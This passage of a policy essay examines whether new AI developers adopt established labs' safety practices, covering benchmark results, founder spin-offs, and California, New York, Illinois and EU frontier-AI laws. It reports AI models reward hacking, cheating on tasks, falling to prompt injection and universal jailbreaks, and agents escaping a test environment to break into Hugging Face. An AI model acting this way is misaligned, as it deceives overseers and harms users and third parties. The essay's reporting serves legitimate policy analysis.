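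Supporters of openness also count outside scrutiny as a safeguard, because researchers can test the weights without the developer's permission. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on specific hacking skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. But the model is usually public by the time such tests begin, so their main use is to warn people and improve the next model. Researchers can also inspect only what the company has published. Liesenfeld (2025) criticised Mistral for withholding its training data, but went too far in arguing that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. Testers can observe what a model does without knowing what it learned from, though they could not check how thoroughly Moonshot had filtered its data.

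### What tests of the models show

Testing a model's behaviour is fairer to companies that don't follow the established developers' procedures, because a developer's paperwork doesn't affect the result. Two projects that run such tests launched on December 1, 2026.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Models receive harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. The score gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones, but models also lose marks for refusing harmless ones. One evaluation draws on FORTRESS. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, it contains over 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to elicit help with weapons, terrorism or crime, each paired with a harmless one. Another evaluation tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The index omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference,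 where people disagree about the correct response, so French or Chinese developers can't easily blame a low score on different values.

Artificial Analysis runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. It tests closed models through their developers' services. If two models each refused 80% of harmful requests, and a classifier on the closed service caught half of the rest, the closed model would score 90% for refusals and the open one 80%, even though both companies had trained their models equally well. This comparison is right for someone worried about a determined attacker, who would also run the open model without a classifier, but it is a poor way to judge which company trains its models more carefully.

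The other project, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, is from Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control. Two of the benchmarks concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. One covers reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is marked. The other covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

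The table shows results from the tracker, reported in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test, reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
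| Prompt injection (Gray Swan) | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) 64.7%; Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open) 94.3% |
| Cheating on tasks (CheatBench) | Claude Opus 5.5 11%; Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Gemini 75%; DeepSeek (open) 75%; Grok 78% |

Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker. The prompt-injection results fit this pattern and suggest that Nvidia's partnership did not secure a good result for its own model. On CheatBench, however, Google's closed Gemini did as badly as DeepSeek, and xAI's closed Grok did slightly worse. Closed models from Google and xAI also had the highest reward-hacking rates in the table. Neither Google's experience as an established developer nor its control of the weights prevented its poor results.

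Open weights are also a weak excuse for a poor score on prompt injection. People who want a model's help with a weapon have a reason to remove its safeguards, but prompt injection harms the users themselves, for example when their agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions. Moonshot could train its model to resist such attacks, and most users would leave that training in place. Developers can also publish the filter along with the model. In August 2026 Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a small safety classifier with open weights that users can choose to run.

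Closed developers' protection against misuse is uneven too. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four closed models in search of universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in an area of risk. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A closed model with weak safeguards may be little harder to misuse than an open one, but its developer can still strengthen those safeguards after reading the results.

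### What a copied model inherits

Newcomers can also learn directly from an established developer's model. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

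A model trained on Claude's answers may also learn to refuse requests if the company keeps Claude's refusals in the training data. But a company that wants Claude's abilities has a reason to discard the refusals. When a separate classifier blocks a question, the new model has no answer to imitate, and it can't acquire the classifier, which isn't part of Claude. The new model might then have neither the dangerous skill nor the habit of refusing to use it.

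The Decoder suggested that something like this explains K3's results in cybersecurity. In July 2026, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did not completely take over a program in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable comparison models succeeded in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about attacks, so any data that Moonshot collected from Claude would contain few answers to them.

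This is an inference from a pattern of scores. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison measured what the models could do, not how often they refused. Open models may also be weaker at difficult tasks generally, as Clark suspects. For a direct measurement, researchers could train two identical models on a stronger model's answers, one with the refusals included and one without, then count how often each refuses the same harmful requests. Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic has published such a comparison for K3.

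Any protection K3 gained from missing data did not last long. K3 scored 32% in the July evaluation on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting a software flaw. In October Moonshot reported a score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, the model whose training data it had filtered. The two scores come from different testers, who may have set up the test differently, but the increase is large for three months.

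## Do founders who leave established developers take the practices with them?

People who move between developers can bring more with them than a new developer can get by copying a model. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind to co-found Mistral in 2023, and several of xAI's first engineers had worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic ranked first, xAI seventh and Mistral last, so having founders from an established developer does not guarantee a high ranking. Research on older industries offers some reasons for this.

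### What spin-offs took from their parents

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied the disk-drive industry from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 companies that entered it, 40 were spin-offs whose founders had all held senior jobs at the parent company. The researchers measured technical know-how by how much data a company's drives stored per square inch, as a share of what the best drive of the same size stored that year. They measured skill at opening markets by how often a company was among the first to sell a new size of drive.

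Spin-offs from technically stronger parents had better technology throughout their lives, but the effect was modest. A parent that scored 0.5 higher raised its spin-off's score by about 0.075. The pattern was clearer for skill at opening markets. A third of the spin-offs whose parents had pioneered markets became pioneers themselves, compared with 7% of the others. Spin-offs also survived better than every other kind of entrant. Some of this may be selection, since good engineers choose good employers and might have built good drives anyway.

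*Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005), which studied every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994, similarly found that knowledge from the parent shaped what a spin-off was like when it started. According to *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Thompson and Klepper, 2005), about one in six entrants with a traceable history were spin-offs, and they typically began with a type of laser that their parent made.

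These results concern technical and commercial knowledge. They suggest that former OpenAI staff can build a strong language model, but not that they will test it for biological dangers.

Law firms are a better comparison for that question because they have little to pass on except their people and how they work. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) traced 513 Silicon Valley law firms over fifty years. Lawyers from other local firms had founded 137 of them. Of these spin-offs, those founded by former name partners (senior lawyers whose names are in the firm's title) failed at less than half the rate of those founded by former associates (salaried junior lawyers). Spin-offs also inherited weakness, failing at about twice the rate of others if their parent firm had recently failed.

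A second study, *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005), examined whether firms promoted women to partner. Spin-offs were more likely to promote a woman if their parent firm had had women partners for much of its history, and less likely if it had long employed women only as associates. Because these effects offset each other, spin-offs as a group did not differ from firms without a local parent. An average across AI spin-offs may also hide opposite effects, given how much Anthropic's and Mistral's practices differ.

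### Skills, routines and beliefs

The founders of these law firms might have copied routines from their old firm, such as how it shared out work or treated part-time staff. They might also have learned to see women as leaders by working with them. Phillips tried to separate these two explanations. For example, a firm might have had a woman partner from its fifth to its tenth year and employed a future founder from its fifteenth to its twentieth. The founder never worked with her, but the firm's routines could still date from her time.

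When the analysis included both factors, the parent's history predicted promotions but the founder's years alongside women partners did not. This suggests that routines mattered more than personal experience, although experience seemed to matter in a smaller sample of firms with only male founders. Phillips did not observe the routines and could not distinguish formal policies from culture. Only 18 of the 134 spin-offs promoted a woman, and the models had about 30 variables, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

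Founders with good intentions can also copy a harmful routine. Some law firms offered generous parental leave and then passed over the women who took it for promotion, so a founder who copied the leave policy could have harmed women's careers at the new firm too. Similarly, someone from OpenAI might set up a safety advisory group that executives can override, because OpenAI's group worked that way.

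Founders who had been associates at their previous law firm followed its treatment of women about three times as closely as founders who had been partners. Associates had usually seen only one way to run a firm, and a new firm without famous founders looked more respectable if it resembled an established one. Partners often left because they disagreed with how their firm worked. Craig Johnson, for example, left Wilson Sonsini, the leading firm in Silicon Valley, and helped start the Venture Law Group, which organised work and shared profits differently, though clients noticed no change in how the lawyers dealt with them.

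The two law-firm studies do not fully agree. In the earlier one, firms founded by name partners resembled their parent firms most in the kinds of law they practised and in their ratio of associates to partners. Senior founders may keep the business they know and change the parts they disliked. Most founders of AI spin-offs held senior jobs, so they may keep the parent's technical methods but make its safety practices stronger or weaker.

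### Anthropic and the first safety framework

Anthropic fits the pattern of founders taking practices with them. Its founders in 2021 included Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research; his sister Daniela, formerly its vice president of safety and policy; and Jack Clark, formerly its policy director. Others had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. They knew how to train such models, and they had seen OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic was also cautious with its first model, Claude, and held it back in 2022.

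Anthropic's founders could not bring a safety framework with them from OpenAI, because OpenAI did not have one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was reaching the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, but it has since weakened that pledge.

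Part of the idea came from METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. So former OpenAI employees at two other organisations helped develop a practice that OpenAI and later Google DeepMind adopted.

OpenAI's version shared Anthropic's main idea of deciding in advance what each test result would require the company to do, but the details differed. It rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk, and allowed release only if a model's rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI also had other reasons to write a framework. The UK government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for safety researchers. Even so, Anthropic, then two years old, set an example for the company its founders had left. The studies of disk drives and law firms were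 not designed to detect influence in that direction.

Timing also limits what other founders could have inherited. Founders can take only what exists when they leave, so Agarwal and colleagues measured a parent company's know-how in the year before the spin-off began. Mistral and xAI started before any developer had a framework, so Mensch had none to bring from Google DeepMind to Mistral, which has not published one. He could still have brought habits of testing and careful release.

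### What the research start-ups owe so far

Founders who left OpenAI in 2024 had a framework to take with them. Ilya Sutskever left in May and Mira Murati in September. Their companies are among the 29 research start-ups that The Economist counted. According to Singh, the 29 had raised $23 billion, but fewer than 35% (at most ten) had a commercial offering, and just over half had published any code.

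The table covers six of these companies. The last column is a judgement about which practices each company should already have adopted, given what it does. The last three companies launched or raised large sums between September 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Founders' background | Product or aim | What outsiders can reasonably expect now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Mainly OpenAI | No public product | Protection of model weights; rules for internal use |
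| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | A tool for customising models; a lower-cost model | Monitoring for misuse; a model card with test results |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | An open model | A model card; tests with safeguards removed, done before release |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI that automates scientific research | Rules for the experiments its AI can run |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google and Stanford | AI that helps people work together | Little until it has a capable model |
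| Flapping Airplanes | Mostly students | Training models on less data | Little until it has a capable model |

METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework in December 2025, and none of the six was among them. This is weak evidence that they neglect safety, because none of them had released a frontier model by then. California's most extensive requirements also do not apply to companies with little revenue.

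Singh quotes Safe Superintelligence's website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and the company says it will keep safety ahead of capability as its systems improve. A founder can easily carry a value like this from one employer to the next. To turn it into a practice, the company would have to choose how to measure safety and capability, and decide what to do if capability pulled ahead. It has no obligation to publish a model card yet, but thieves could steal its weights, and its own staff could misuse a dangerous model, long before any release.

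It can put off a product for years. Singh reports that it has raised $8 billion in total, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Mint reported in early 2026 that Sutskever has told investors little except that he has promising ideas to investigate. A company without customers avoids commercial pressure to release too soon, but it also has no customers who will ask to see its test results. Investors could ask, but the questions Mint describes were about loyalty. David Munichiello of the investment firm GV wanted to know whether founders would stay for ten years or needed money for their houses.

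Thinking Machines Lab had safety work to do before it released its own model, because its first product, Tinker, lets customers train existing models further. A customer could use that kind of service to remove a model's refusals. The company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers a different problem, flaws in its systems that an intruder could exploit. The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who look for such flaws in good faith. The policy excludes "model safety issues", so this protection does not cover testing whether a model helps with weapons, although the policy gives a separate address for reporting such problems. Software companies commonly have policies like this, so it is poor evidence that the founders brought anything specific from OpenAI.

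Reflection is the clearest case of a company that already has obligations, because it has released an open model. A missing model card or missing test results would be a real gap at Reflection, but not yet at Safe Superintelligence. Reflection's founders left Google DeepMind in early 2024, shortly before it published its framework, so they would also have had to learn this practice from outside.

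Two of the youngest companies, Humans& and Flapping Airplanes, would make useful comparisons later. Humans& has founders from companies with very different safety practices. In Phillips's 2002 study, law firms whose founders came from several parent firms failed somewhat more often than those with one parent, perhaps because the founders had to reconcile different ways of working. The result was weak, however, and only 19 firms had several parents. Flapping Airplanes has almost no parent. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford when he started it with his brother and a 21-year-old, and they chose to recruit beginners instead of well-known researchers. If Flapping Airplanes later runs the same dangerous-capability evaluations as the spin-offs, its founders will not have learned them at an established developer.

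### Who left, and why

*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects the histories of leading spin-offs in three industries. Eight of the nine in the early American car industry began with a dispute. Two teams of engineers and managers left after their employer rejected a car they had proposed, and others left over patents or control of the company. In Klepper and Thompson's theory, colleagues form different views of the best direction, and those in charge sometimes fail to recognise a good idea. The sample consists of successful spin-offs, and some of the evidence is the founders' own testimony, so these histories probably overstate how often people leave over a principle.

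In the disk-drive study, companies that were strong in either technology or opening new markets produced more spin-offs, but companies strong in both produced fewer, apparently because employees saw the company use their work. By analogy, a developer that funds good safety research but ignores it when deciding on releases would be a likely source of safety-minded spin-offs.

If new developers' practices differ because their founders were protesting against the companies they left, founders who left over safety should build stricter companies. Anthropic fits this explanation, since its founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leadership about how to develop AI responsibly. Elon Musk is a strong counterexample. He co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and has accused it for years of betraying its mission, including on safety, yet xAI's safety and deployment practices are much weaker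 than OpenAI's.

The founders' previous jobs explain these cases better. Anthropic's founders included the people who had run safety and policy at OpenAI. The founding teams of xAI and Mistral were mostly researchers and engineers, who knew how to build models but had less experience deciding whether to release them. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, particularly since they also differ in their leaders, countries and attitudes to open weights. At Anthropic the two explanations are also hard to separate, because the people who worked on safety were among those who disagreed.

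Comparing Safe Superintelligence with Thinking Machines Lab may eventually show whether founders' experience or leaving in protest matters more. Sutskever had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, and in November 2023 he helped remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, before changing his mind. His departure looked like a protest, although he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Murati said she wanted time for her own exploration, but one of her co-founders, Lilian Weng, had led the OpenAI team responsible for making released models safe. Thinking Machines Lab's evaluations and model cards should resemble OpenAI's if experience matters most, while Safe Superintelligence should set the stricter limits if protest matters more. Thinking Machines Lab released a model in November 2026, so its practices can now be examined, but Safe Superintelligence has not yet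 released anything to compare.

Founders can also leave the companies they start. Mint reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, went to Meta in October 2025, and that two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. A practice that exists only as a founder's habit can end when the founder leaves, which is one reason to write it down and give other people the authority to enforce it.

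People who leave in protest don't always found a new company. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superintelligence research with Sutskever, left in the same month, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Singh reports that he warned that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, and anyone who left to found a better company would face the same competition.

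## Do laws make newcomers adopt the practices?

A careful company spends time and money on tests that its rivals can skip. A law can remove that disadvantage by applying to all of them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. The EU has been able to fine developers under its own rules since August 2026. But the main duties in the American laws apply to companies with large revenues, which most newcomers do not yet have.

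### How California made the framework compulsory

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

Under the law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or starts training one intending to exceed that number. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The company is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

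A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a model card. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months.

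California lets each company write its own rules and set its own thresholds, but a company that breaks its rules violates state law. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Lawmakers had considered a tougher version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

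### A start-up with $2 billion and no revenue

Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion, has no revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It is a frontier developer because it has used twice the threshold amount of compute, but it is not a large one because investment does not count as revenue. An investor's own revenue would count only if the investor controlled the start-up, so a minority stake held by Nvidia would make no difference.

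By the day it releases the model, the start-up must publish a short transparency report. The report gives the start-up's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The start-up does not have to run a dangerous-capability evaluation or report one.

After release, the developer does not have to publish anything more until it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

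If the start-up never releases the model, it does not have to publish anything, even if its staff use the model every day. This would apply to Safe Superintelligence if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model never released | Model released, little revenue | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about the model | No | Yes | Yes, on release |
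| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes, even without a release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | No | Yes, on release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Maximum fine per violation | None | None | $1 million |

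SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that ignored the transparency report requirement would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

If the start-up releases its model in January 2027 and earns $600 million by December, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, because the law counts the previous calendar year's revenue. It could therefore sell the model for almost a year before it had to publish a framework.

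The compute test excludes other newcomers. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models at the time did not, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

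### What New York gave up and Illinois added

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have treated the start-up differently. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, whatever they earned. If the start-up's chips each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, its training run would take about 139 million chip-hours and cost about $280 million. The start-up would therefore have needed a safety protocol and a yearly independent audit, and it would have been barred from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

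The first version also covered models that a company had distilled from a frontier model, even if training them took little computing power. A compute threshold easily misses newcomers that distill established developers' models, but this version could have covered them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's two tests. It has no audit requirement, deployment ban, rule for distilled models or special protection for whistleblowers.

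New York is stricter than California in a few respects. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large ones must also file a statement naming their main owners and help pay for the office that supervises them. For large developers only, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial regulator can add reporting duties without new legislation.

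Illinois restored the audit requirement. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that from 2028 large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and that a company has 90 days to hire one after it becomes a large frontier developer. The start-up in the example would have until the end of March 2028. It would then have to post a redacted audit report, which would make it much harder to publish a framework without following it.

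### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is a tenth of the American one, and the EU has no revenue test. If the start-up offered its model in Europe, it would have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm even if it had no revenue.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Only providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

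Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the law and has to find another way to demonstrate that it does.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit for a start-up without revenue is €15 million. At a turnover of €500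 million, where the two limits are equal, the EU's maximum is roughly fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

### What regulators have done so far

OpenAI, an established developer, was the first company to be publicly accused of violating SB 53. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required at that level to keep the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test of such independence.

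The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about following it. A newcomer's lawyers could instead take the dispute as a reason to advise the company to keep its promises vague.

xAI may have missed a deadline under the same law, because the date on its Grok 4.5 model card is six days after the release. xAI would have complied if it had published the same information elsewhere in time. Neither case is publicly known to have led to a fine.

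SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

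The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some requests concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish a summary was already a year old, but nobody had been able to enforce it. Many companies evidently did not hurry to comply, even though a summary is much easier to produce than a biological evaluation.

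SB 53 does not seem to have led many new companies to adopt frameworks either. The number of published frameworks stayed at about twelve through 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already had frameworks, and most companies without one had too little revenue or used too little computing power to be covered, or were based abroad. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. The law may therefore do more to preserve the practice than to spread it, although a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

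### Documents written for regulators

Anthropic now has two safety documents. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and similar rules. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company tests for these dangers, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice.

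OpenAI separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework in much the same way. Having two documents lets a company make ambitious promises in one without making all of them legally binding. It also means newcomers may copy only the compliance document, meeting the regulators' requirements but missing whatever the established developer does beyond them.

Newcomers can also start from an editable, public-domain template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is based mainly on the EU Code's safety and security chapter and contains sample text for an imaginary developer, with gaps for companies to fill. For example, a model crosses the template's cyberattack threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

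The template's biology threshold relies directly on the established developers' judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken precautions because one of their models might have been able to help non-experts make biological weapons. The template treats any model that performs similarly to those models on biology benchmarks as having crossed the threshold, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This gives a newcomer that cannot afford a laboratory trial a sensible default, but if the three developers are wrong, the newcomer will repeat their mistake.

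In the adoption model described earlier, writing a document cost a company 1 unit and doing the work cost another 5. If a template cuts the cost of writing to 0.2, publishing alone becomes worthwhile when 2% of peers appear to have the practice, instead of 10%. The threshold for adopting the full practice also falls, from 60% to 52%. But the work still costs 5 units, so companies have as much incentive as before to publish the document and skip the work.

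A template could still improve the documents. Later adopters often failed to say when they would test or how hard they would try to bring out a model's abilities, and METR supplies text on both. METR also warns that the safeguards it lists may not be enough, and leaves companies to write their own threshold for harmful manipulation. A company that fills these gaps with thresholds suited to its own models has used the template well. If several companies publish the sample text almost unchanged, they probably copied it without much thought.

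Copying the template can also be risky for a large developer in California, because SB 53 makes the copied text binding. Under the template, a company whose model crosses the biology threshold must confirm that thousands of hours of attacks cannot find a universal jailbreak, and must not publish the model's weights. Moonshot or Mistral would probably delete the promise not to publish weights. Readers may learn more about a company's plans from the sentences it removes from a template than from those it keeps.

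### Delays without a written standard

In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of worries about cyberattacks. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one by one during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Similar worries had blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable earlier that month.

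Transformer called this a licensing regime in practice, though officials had set no standard for what made a model safe to release. It welcomed the government's willingness to act and hoped clearer rules would follow. Axios had reported that officials wanted time to finish their own system for testing models.

These interventions had more immediate force than SB 53, which does not allow California to stop a release. They also gave newcomers little to copy, because a start-up cannot prepare for an unpublished threshold. Both models came from established developers, so any newcomer with a weaker model gained some time to catch up. Other young companies lost access to tools they needed. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over its restrictions on Anthropic's models and called the harm to its business "existential".

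Congress has not replaced this improvised system. None of the three major proposals before it had become law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. A newcomer deciding whether to build a compliance team can't be sure the state laws will last.

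### Do the rules protect established developers?

Critics of AI regulation argue that it helps the companies already at the top. OpenAI and Anthropic have lawyers, evaluation teams and finished frameworks, so a new duty costs them little extra, while a newcomer has to build all of this before it can compete. On this view, it is suspicious that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI now wants it strengthened. Vague duties make the problem worse, because a rich company can pay for a longer dispute with its auditor than a start-up can. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported an objection from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions.

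The state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting small companies. Suppose a framework, its tests and an audit cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 1% for one just above the $500 million threshold. It would have been 5% at California's earlier threshold of $100 million. A start-up below the threshold pays almost nothing. The federal law Anthropic proposes would also apply only to established developers of the most capable models, which suggests the company isn't trying to burden new rivals.

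The objection is stronger against the EU's rules, under which a company without revenue can face the full duties for a systemic-risk model. It is stronger still against the White House's unwritten rules, because OpenAI can negotiate directly with senior officials and a young company usually cannot. Clear published tests, even strict ones, would help newcomers more than case-by-case approval.

Exempting newcomers is risky because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as OpenAI's before the start-up has any revenue. California's lawmakers accepted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. One of the department's tasks is to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies. A start-up with $2 billion in the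 bank but little revenue would ordinarily count as well resourced, but the current revenue test excludes it.

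## Do newcomers follow established developers on energy, emissions and pollution?

Safety frameworks don't cover energy, so a newcomer that adopted Anthropic's would get no guidance from it on powering a data centre. A company's environmental practices are separate, and can include reporting the emissions of its whole business, publishing figures for a single model or query, choosing cleaner electricity, using less water, and limiting the noise and pollution that reach people living near its data centres.

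### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report

Google DeepMind's emissions are part of Google's, which Google has reported for about a decade. Brandt (2026) announced in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google had signed contracts in 2025 for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

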